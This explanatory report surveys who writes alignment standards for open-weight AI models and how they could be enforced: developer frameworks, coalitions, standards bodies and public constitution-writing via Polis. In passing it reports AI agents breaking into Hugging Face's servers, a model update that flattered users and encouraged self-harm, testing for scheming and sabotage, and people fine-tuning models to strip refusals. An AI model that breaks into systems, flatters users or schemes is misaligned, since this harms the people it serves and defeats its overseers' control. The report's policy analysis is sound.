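# Alignment Standards for Open-Source AI: Who Sets Them and How They Could Be Enforced

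## What is an alignment standard, and what changes once a model's weights are public?

An alignment standard is a shared written rule on how an AI model should behave, or on the steps its makers must take to ensure that behaviour. A company that keeps its model private can apply such a rule directly, because it trains the model, runs it on its own computers and can change it at any time. Many developers instead publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its answers. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model, alter it and pass it on, so no single company can apply the standard to every copy.

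The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The Chinese company Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which the company says trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in certain categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

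There are good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model from the inside, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt it themselves. Open weights can also help with security work. CBS News reports that in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models. Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on closed ones wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Any workable standard has to assume that developers will keep releasing these models.

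### Behaviour, process and documentation

A behaviour standard states what the model itself should do. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024. Among other things, it ranks whose instructions the model should follow when those of OpenAI, a business building on the model and the end user conflict. Compliance depends on how the model answers, so changing the weights can make the model stop complying.

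A process standard binds the people who make the model. A recent example is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It recommends that a developer attack its own model before release by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) as a malicious user would, then measure the worst it can do. The developer next compares the result with what existing tools allow and places the model in one of three zones: green for full release of the weights, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for stopping release. Changes that other people later make to the weights don't affect whether the developer followed these steps, so compliance is weak evidence of how an altered copy behaves.

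Documentation standards govern what developers must disclose. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has one as part of the scheme set out in *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024). Even the scheme's lowest grade requires a model card and a data card. The model card should cover intended uses, test results, risks and mitigations, and the data card should describe the composition and collection of the training data. A developer could fully meet this standard by candidly documenting a badly behaved model. That documentation would still be useful, since it may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether the developer ran any safety tests.

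### What counts as open

Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters but the training data and code may stay secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, published a stricter Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

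Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports how existing systems did when volunteers tested them against it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 met the definition. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications and will not review individual AI systems, even when developers claim the open-source label.

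Critics have attacked the definition most sharply for not requiring developers to release all their training data. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is the source code of a neural network, so it makes no sense to let developers withhold it. The Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data, and that a stricter rule would shut out fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data, and leave open-source AI a tiny niche. For alignment standards, the dispute matters mainly for verification. Outsiders who have only a description of the data must trust it, because they cannot check whether the developer really removed, say, virology protocols. Access to the data does not affect control over the released model, because the weights alone are enough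 to run and alter it.

White and colleagues break openness down further, into 17 components and three classes:

| Class | What the developer must release under open licences |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final parameters, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | All of the above, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting tools |
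| I, Open Science | All of the above, plus a research paper, data-processing code, intermediate versions of the parameters and the training datasets (these under any licence or none) |

A Class III release doesn't have to include training code, so a model can qualify as an "Open Model" without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

Neither scheme allows restrictions on use. The rule comes from software. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licences from excluding any person, group or field of activity, and gives genetic research as one example of a field that must stay open. A licence may warn users about export laws, but it may not include those laws in its own terms. The AI definition keeps this rule and extends it to modification "for any purpose, including to change its output". A clause that forbids using the model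 for weapons research violates the freedom to use it, and one that requires every later version to keep the model's refusals violates the freedom to modify it.

An open-source licence therefore cannot require later users to preserve a model's values, though the original developer may train the model on whatever principles it likes. The Initiative acknowledges this and treats responsible development, including government regulation, as a separate matter. Developers who want to forbid certain uses cannot call their models open source. The research collaboration BigScience released its model BLOOM under a licence that restricts use, so White and colleagues class it as "source-available" rather than open. The software definition does, however, let a licence require modified versions to carry a different name or version number, on the ground that users have a right to know who is responsible for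 what they run.

### The controls that a developer loses

Users of a closed model never hold a copy of it. They send requests to computers that the developer controls, and those computers send back answers. Developers depend on this arrangement to monitor use, filter content, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model after launch.

Monitoring means reading the traffic, or having software read it. According to CBS News, Anthropic learned this way that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, no requests reach the developer. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as inferring likely abuse from what happens on comparable closed systems or watching the altered versions that people post in public, but concede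 that these do not fully replace monitoring.

A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers can publish one alongside the weights, but users can run the model without it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, still sees some value in publishing filters. It argues in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other firms can build them into products. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights come with every copy of the model, though further training can remove them.

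Account bans work only when people need an account to use the model. A hosting site can require registration before download, but this controls only the initial download from that page and does little about what happens to the file afterward. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how to modify weights.

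*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases to show how public weights limit patching. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could release a corrected version, but the original would remain available and each user would decide whether to switch.

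A company can cut off all access to a closed model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US government order required it to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute on the evening of the suspension. One call succeeded just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and the next failed a minute later. Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Had the weights been public, the same order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but every existing copy would have kept working.

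Taking down an open model still has some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can find the model rehosted elsewhere or copy it from someone who stored it. Control over closed models is also imperfect. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override its guardrails that way, but the company can still see the customer and close the account.

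### Three senses of "no central developer"

Discussions of open models often run together three situations in which nobody is in charge.

In the simplest case, a known developer releases the weights and loses control of them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Regulators and customers know whom to ask about the model's training and testing, and a process or documentation standard can bind OpenAI until release. After that, OpenAI can advise users but cannot make them do anything.

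Responsibility is harder to assign when an unknown party has altered the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that open models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions. The original developer may be easy to identify but did not make the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm in such cases. A standard addressed to developers does not reach the person who altered the model. An effective measure must either be built into the weights and resist removal or apply where copies are distributed.

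In decentralised training, many separate owners contribute computers over the internet to train a model together, so no single company controls it even before release. A standard for such a model has to start as an agreement among the participants about the data, the training objective and the terms of release, and they have to reach it while they can still influence the result. Once the weights are public, strangers can alter the model like any other, and they may not admit to having made the altered versions.

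### One model in four copies

To see what each measure can reach, suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion parameters to follow a behaviour standard that requires it, among other things, to refuse to help with biological weapons. The developer tests the model and publishes the weights. At four bits per parameter, they take up about 16 gigabytes, small enough for a single high-end consumer graphics card. But Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Some months later, the developer's model exists in four copies.

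| Copy | What it is | Who answers for it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The original release, on the developer's page at a public host | The developer | Weights, licence, model card |
| B | An insurance firm's fine-tune on a public host, which names A as its parent | The firm, for its own changes | Weights and a description of the changes |
| C | An anonymous re-upload that names no parent | Nobody whom an outsider can identify | Weights, with no record of their origin |
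| D | A private copy that someone runs offline | Its operator, if anyone learns that it exists | Nothing |

Copy C may be identical to A, or its uploader may have trained the refusals out of it; a visitor to the page cannot tell which. Anonymous uploads can also pass for the work of a known developer. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an uploader who imitated the name of an OpenAI open-weight model, copied its description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software. Before Hugging Face disabled the page, it reached the top of the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the uploader probably inflated that figure. The harm came from the script rather than from altered weights, but someone could disguise altered weights in the same way.

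Suppose the developer discovers that a certain phrasing makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse, and publishes corrected weights. Visitors to page A get the new version from that day. To get the fix, the insurance firm has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected weights at its own expense, and it may decide that the flaw does not matter for handling claims. Nobody knows whom to notify about C. The operator of D works offline and may never hear about the correction.

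## Who writes standards for open models today?

Unless it worked in China, the developer in that example most likely wrote the behaviour standard it trained its model to follow, because few outside bodies have tried to say how an open model should behave. Companies that publish weights set their own rules on behaviour and release. Industry coalitions and formal standards bodies also publish documents that companies can choose to adopt.

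### Developers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers three sources of catastrophe: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta's staff test each frontier model before adding safeguards. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, then assign it a risk level. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a scenario that ends in catastrophe. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could do so even without a release, or if it would make such a scenario possible for the first time and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. In both cases, Meta may release the model only after the same two executives decide that safeguards have brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

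Meta bases a model's cybersecurity risk level on test results. Testers give the model simple hacking exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, with ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, it stays at moderate risk or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until it has finished harder tests. One complete attack on a realistic corporate network, without setting off an alarm, would confirm the high rating. When Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also trains the model further in the dangerous field before testing.

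Meta's safeguards include refusals. One example in the framework is a biological-weapons test on which a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes a closed model that probably reached the high level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection, recorded strong refusal scores and released the model inside its own assistant. Those refusals would have counted for much less if Meta had published the weights, because the framework requires it to consider attackers who retrain an open model. Meta has published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer, which it trained partly on Muse Spark's outputs. According to Verdict, Meta says it assessed Muse Glimmer for open release under the framework.

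Meta wrote this policy itself, but California can penalise the company for breaking it. Since January 2026 a state law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets each company choose its own risk thresholds. Within Meta, employees can report breaches in confidence to an internal governance team and to the two executives who approve releases. Publicity adds some outside pressure, though until recently the public had little to look at. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to publish one. The framework's second version commits Meta to publish a report on its tests, safeguards and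 reasons with every frontier release, open or closed. Meta may redact trade secrets from these reports, but outsiders can now at least notice when one is missing.

Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to publish it. Besides running its own tests, it gave four organisations early access:

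- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and self-harm.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because it assumed someone else would. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than people could already get from other open-weight models, so the company went ahead.

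Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to more capable models in stages. A few vetted users would first send requests to a model on the company's computers, then the public would get monitored access, and the company would publish the weights last, if at all. Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model can be an intermediate stage. The company calls its post a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should halt progress.

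That leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to, and the documentation released with Inkling does not help much. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories and that the document on training data contained almost no information.

Thinking Machines and Meta treat behaviour separately from release. Thinking Machines wrote a model spec for Inkling, and Scale AI's testers looked for violations of it. Meta has promised to publish its own model spec, covering honesty, obedience to instructions, refusals and willingness to be shut down, and to report how well each model follows it. OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain, so any developer may copy or adapt it without permission. A company's private rules could therefore become shared ones, but other developers don't have to adopt them, and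 those that do can change any part they dislike.

### Coalitions

A model developer's policy covers only what that developer does. In April 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, held a workshop with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to work out what everyone else who handles an open model should do. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang drew 15 measures from the workshop in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* and considered how to divide them among four groups: the providers who train and release a model, the adapters who fine-tune it, the services that host it, and the developers who build applications on it.

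Their example of sexual images made without the subject's consent shows why one group cannot prevent misuse alone. Providers can screen such material out of the training data. Providers and adapters can add filters. Hosts can take down models tailored to produce the images, and application developers can detect the images and give users a way to report them. Social media companies can then limit their spread. If an adapter removes the provider's filter, the host can still take down the model.

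The paper also distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse. Clear guidance may help a careless business that deploys a model without testing it, but it will not deter someone who wants to remove the safeguards. The paper adds that a company's place in the chain does not reliably indicate what it can do. A host that only stores files cannot see how people use them, while one that also runs the models for customers can monitor use much as an application developer can.

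The paper presented this division of duties as an "initial workshop consensus", marked some assignments as needing further work, and left open which group was best placed to carry out each measure. No company signed it. A host that ignored it in 2024 faced no consequence from Partnership on AI, and would face none today. It was useful mostly because it got policymakers to look beyond the original developer.

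The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is more formally organised. It consists of two American non-profits, a charity and a trade association, each with its own governing board, and its members are organisations. The Alliance requires every project it supports to name its leaders, explain how they make decisions, and disclose where the code, data and funding came from. It normally releases the weights of models from its own projects under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. It will consider other licences for models from projects that members run themselves, because many developers like to attach safe-use terms.

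These rules apply to the people who run projects and don't cover how a model should answer. The Alliance can end its support for a project that breaks them, and it reserves the right to "rally the community and its resources" to fix the problem, preferably by the simplest means available. These sanctions matter to a project that depends on the Alliance's help or reputation, but they have little effect on someone who has downloaded the finished model.

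The newest coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, grew out of the break-in at Hugging Face. NVIDIA announced it on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen founding members, and within about a week it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation has since taken it over and vets applicants. Members contribute security software, and five of them (NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat) led drafting of the group's first proposed standard, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

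SAFE would work somewhat like airlines' schemes for reporting near misses. Members would report security incidents and misbehaving AI agents in confidence. The exchange would analyse each report, alert others who might be affected, look for recurring failures and then recommend controls. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would face deadlines, including 72 hours to notify customers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a way to start a discussion. In early September the alliance was still collecting comments on the draft, which is not binding until members adopt a final version.

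This kind of exchange could reach some copies that the original developer cannot. The insurance firm in the earlier example could report a failure in its fine-tuned model, and other firms using the same parent model could learn of it within days. But the anonymous uploader and the person running a copy offline would have no reason to take part.

NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, so it gains from wide use of open weights. The alliance is also partly a response to the prospect of regulation. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) quotes Mark Weatherford, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, as wanting to "get in front of this conversation" about new laws. Asked whether rivals would share information, he said success depended on the participants and pointed to how many had joined.

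Google, Meta and OpenAI all publish open-weight models and signed the July letter in defence of open weights, but none was a member of the alliance in October. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed the letter, and it has not joined the alliance either. A company risks more by telling competitors about its own security failures than by signing a letter to policymakers.

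### Formal standards bodies

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. National standards bodies vote on drafts, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. An organisation that follows the standard must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

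A company that wants ISO certification hires an independent certification firm, because ISO does not certify companies itself. A national accreditation authority should have checked that firm. The auditors first read the company's documents, then check whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and the certification firm can suspend or withdraw it if the company leaves serious failings uncorrected. The law generally does not require a certificate, but a company without one may lose customers who insist on it. This can be a strong incentive for companies that sell to banks or hospitals.

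The certificate covers the organisation, and only the part of its work that it chose to submit. One certified company could train a model that answers nearly anything while another trains one that refuses constantly, provided each followed its own policy. Someone who fine-tunes a certified company's model does not inherit the certificate, and the original company does not lose it if the fine-tuned version is dangerous.

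In Europe, the main forum is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request, and national standards bodies vote on the results. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies that don't follow the standard have to show compliance by other means.

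The Commission's request covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or setting the price of health insurance. It mostly doesn't apply to developers that publish general-purpose models. It would apply to the insurance firm if the firm used its fine-tuned copy to price health policies, whoever trained the original. The EU has a separate, voluntary code of practice for the original developer. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warning downstream users about risks.

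Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft documents, take public comments and publish the result without a vote. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing. It applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, open or closed, and carries no penalty. Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that no enforceable American framework specifically governed open-weight models, which left NIST's voluntary framework as the closest thing to a national standard.

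China's counterpart is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a second version a year later, and a third dated September 2026. The first version already warned that flaws in a base model can pass to models fine-tuned from it, and it gave separate guidance to developers, service providers and users. Secondary accounts disagree about whether the passages on open-source communities belong to version 2.0 or 3.0. The framework is guidance, but TC260 also writes technical standards that Chinese regulators use to decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

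### Plenty of rules on process, few on values

Most of these texts specify what an organisation should do or disclose, but rarely what a model should value or how it should choose between, say, honesty and kindness.

| Text | What it mainly governs | What it says about a model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework | Testing, release decisions, public reports | Promises a separate model spec |
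| Thinking Machines' post | Testing and staged release | Leaves them to the company's own model spec |
| Srikumar and colleagues | Duties of providers, adapters, hosts and application developers | Lists harms to prevent |
| AI Alliance project rules | Licences, origin of data and code, decision-making | Nothing |
| SAFE draft | Reporting of incidents and near misses | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management, records, risk assessment | Leaves them to each organisation's policy |
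| NIST framework | Risk management | Names broad qualities, such as safety, fairness and privacy |
| TC260's 2024 security requirements | Training data, testing and operation of public AI services | Requires respect for "core socialist values" |

The TC260 requirements go furthest. They list 31 risks, including content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of personal rights. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and when staff check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The provider must also keep a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer and another of questions that it should not refuse. An outside body wrote this behaviour standard, and regulators can enforce it. However, it governs services offered to the public in China, so it does not apply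 to a Chinese developer's weights once someone downloads them abroad.

Process standards are easier to agree on than standards for how a model should behave. Companies with very different views on sexual content or political neutrality can all accept a duty to test a model and record the results, and an auditor can check whether they did. Process standards also let each company keep control of its product. Agreeing on behaviour would require someone to decide whose values count, which is why some researchers have turned to public deliberation.

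### Is there a common standard for release yet?

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels institute, concluded in July 2025 that there was no commonly adopted standard for deciding when, or under what conditions, a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a similar one after minimal testing. The researchers proposed releasing models in tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. The institute's *Can open weight models ever be safe* adds that developers might eventually restrict some weights to verified users.

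Developers have since come closer to agreeing on how to test open models. Meta, Thinking Machines and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI all have the developer fine-tune a model as an attacker might, then measure what it can do. This agreement matters because tests that leave refusals in place can make an open model look much safer than it is.

Developers have not agreed on what result should stop a release. In its cyberattack scenarios, Meta considers whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open-weight models people could already download. If several such models already give substantial help with a certain kind of attack, a new model that gives the same help could rate as high risk under Meta's approach but add almost no danger under Thinking Machines' approach.

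Developers have a reasonable case for comparing a model with those already available, since withholding one that is no more dangerous than its rivals protects hardly anyone. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each is slightly more dangerous than the last, but within the accepted margin, the total risk can rise a long way without any single release appearing to cause it. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models isn't enough. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

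Shared measurements are beginning to appear. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that NVIDIA built with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. It combines common definitions of risk, tests, and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests find. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the definitions into a public index that compares open-weight and closed models. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a developer cannot earn a good score by making its model refuse everything.

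This comes closer to a common behaviour standard than anything else the coalitions have produced, and it is modestly enforceable because a poor public score may put off business customers. It also gives two companies with an interest in selling AI a large say in what counts as a risk. A ranking does not determine which models are too dangerous to publish. Developers now have more policies to choose from and better ways of comparing models, but each still makes that decision for itself, as was found in 2025.

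### Who is missing

The people who make most of the altered models have almost no part in writing these standards. In 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues, and GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, with growing numbers of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Individuals or small teams run many such projects. An individual may contribute to an AI Alliance project, but only organisations can be members. ISO works through national committees, where someone has to pay for experts to attend meetings over several years, and it charges for the finished text. SAFE is easier to take part in, since anyone with a GitHub account can read the draft and comment, but it is unclear whether the five companies that led the drafting will act on those comments.

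Leaving fine-tuners out makes the rules worse as well as less fair. Thinking Machines may be able to afford required outside testing, but a student who adapts its model over a weekend may not. If the rules don't allow for that difference, small developers will probably ignore them, and the standard will fail where models are most often altered. A drafting group that included some of these developers might learn which checks they would actually run.

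Users outside the United States, Europe and China have even less influence. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the British organisation OpenUK, responded to the founding of the Open Secure AI Alliance by saying that "a more global and geographically-inclusive approach is needed" (Lwin, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Hugging Face join 30 others*). Governments have had trouble agreeing too. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI for the public but set no terms for releasing advanced models.

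Thinking Machines tested how Inkling handled harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. That is a serious effort, but it leaves out thousands of other languages, whose speakers may depend on an open model because no company offers a closed one that serves them well. If Inkling's refusals fail in Hausa or Quechua, the people who use it every day are best placed to notice, but none of these texts gives them a vote on what the model should have refused.

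## How can a community decide which values a model should follow?

If a model's weights are public, Hausa speakers who dislike what it refuses to do can change it without a seat on a standards committee. They can write their own constitution, a list of principles for training or steering a model, and apply it to their own copy. The usual procedure is to recruit members, collect proposed principles and put them to a vote. The community then identifies which members tend to vote alike, selects the principles with broad support, turns those into training data or instructions, and tests the resulting model.

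Much of this procedure comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on giving the public a say over AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. It used a closed model, so the participants depended on Anthropic to train it. The method has outlasted that model, which is long obsolete. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that Anthropic's way of training suited public input because it steers a model through written principles, which ordinary people can read and help to write.

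### Recruiting members and collecting principles

The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. The organisers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out some people who are affected by AI but know little about it.

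Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a consultation that asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They answered on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, which shows participants one short statement at a time to agree with, disagree with or pass on. Participants can also add statements for others to vote on. The organisers wrote 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, they required people to vote 30 times before adding a statement.

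Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, abusive statements, and requests that training could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

Organisers have a lot of influence at this stage. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis consultations on many subjects and found that organisers had typically written 23 statements before voting began. Organisers also decide who hears about the consultation, and they can reject any statement without Polis notifying the person who submitted it.

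The software also has an influence, because Polis is designed to favor statements that earlier participants liked when choosing what to show. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous support gets 121 times the priority of one with unanimous opposition, other things being equal. Later participants therefore see a selection of the community's views that is skewed toward popular statements. A programming error turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, which made the selection fairer, apparently by accident.

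### Finding groups and scoring principles

Under simple majority rule, the largest faction could write the whole constitution. Polis is meant to prevent this by identifying groups of people who vote alike. It places every participant on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and then divides the map into clusters. The organisers do not define these groups in advance. The 2023 vote produced two groups. The published chart lists 708 members in one and 386 in the other, which adds up to more than the 1,002 participants reported in the paper.

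Each statement then gets a score for group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the official Polis documentation, gives the calculation under a slightly different name. For each group, add one to the number of people who agreed and two to the number who voted, and divide the first figure by the second. Then multiply the results for all the groups:

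score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The added numbers start every group at one half before anyone votes and keep the first few votes from counting too much.

Suppose a community of 100 people contains one group of 90 and another of 10, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
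| Statement 1 | 81 | 2 | 83% | 82/92 × 3/12 ≈ 0.22 |
| Statement 2 | 63 | 7 | 70% | 64/92 × 8/12 ≈ 0.46 |

Majority rule selects Statement 1, which most of the small group rejects. Group-aware consensus selects Statement 2, which 70% of each group supports. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process still involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The paper is right that people who disagree with the result still have to live with it, but under group-aware consensus a large overall majority is not enough for a statement to be selected.

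The score protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. Polis always looks for between two and five groups. It also builds each grouping on the previous one as votes come in, so the order of events can affect the outcome. When Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 consultations from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the published number in only 70. The recalculated groups are not necessarily better, but a principle that passes with one set of groups could fail with another. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

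Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on any single division of the community. People who agree about politics may disagree about religion, so dividing the community only into left and right would not protect a religious minority spread across both sides.

Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also favour a small group over everyone else. Suppose a community has groups of 70 and 30 people, and 60 people support each of two statements. The first has the support of 60% of each group, so it scores 0.36 (leaving out the added ones and twos). The second has the support of all 30 people in the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one. It scores 0.43, even though most of the large group did not support it. Remesh, another consultation platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so it would rank the first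 statement higher.

Blair and colleagues instead propose using many divisions at once. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, divide the participants into those who approved it and those who did not, and measure how well the statement being scored does in both groups. Its final score is the average over all these divisions. In their tests, this method handled missing votes much better than Polis did, which matters in practice because most participants vote on only a fraction of the statements.

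### What the public's principles did to the model

The organisers of the 2023 experiment took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. With two groups, that requires roughly 85% agreement in each, so neither statement in the example above would have qualified. The organisers then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

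In the first stage of training, the model revised its own answers to fit the principles and learned from the revisions. In the second, it produced pairs of answers, an AI judged which answer fitted the principles better, and those judgements served as the reward. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

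| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

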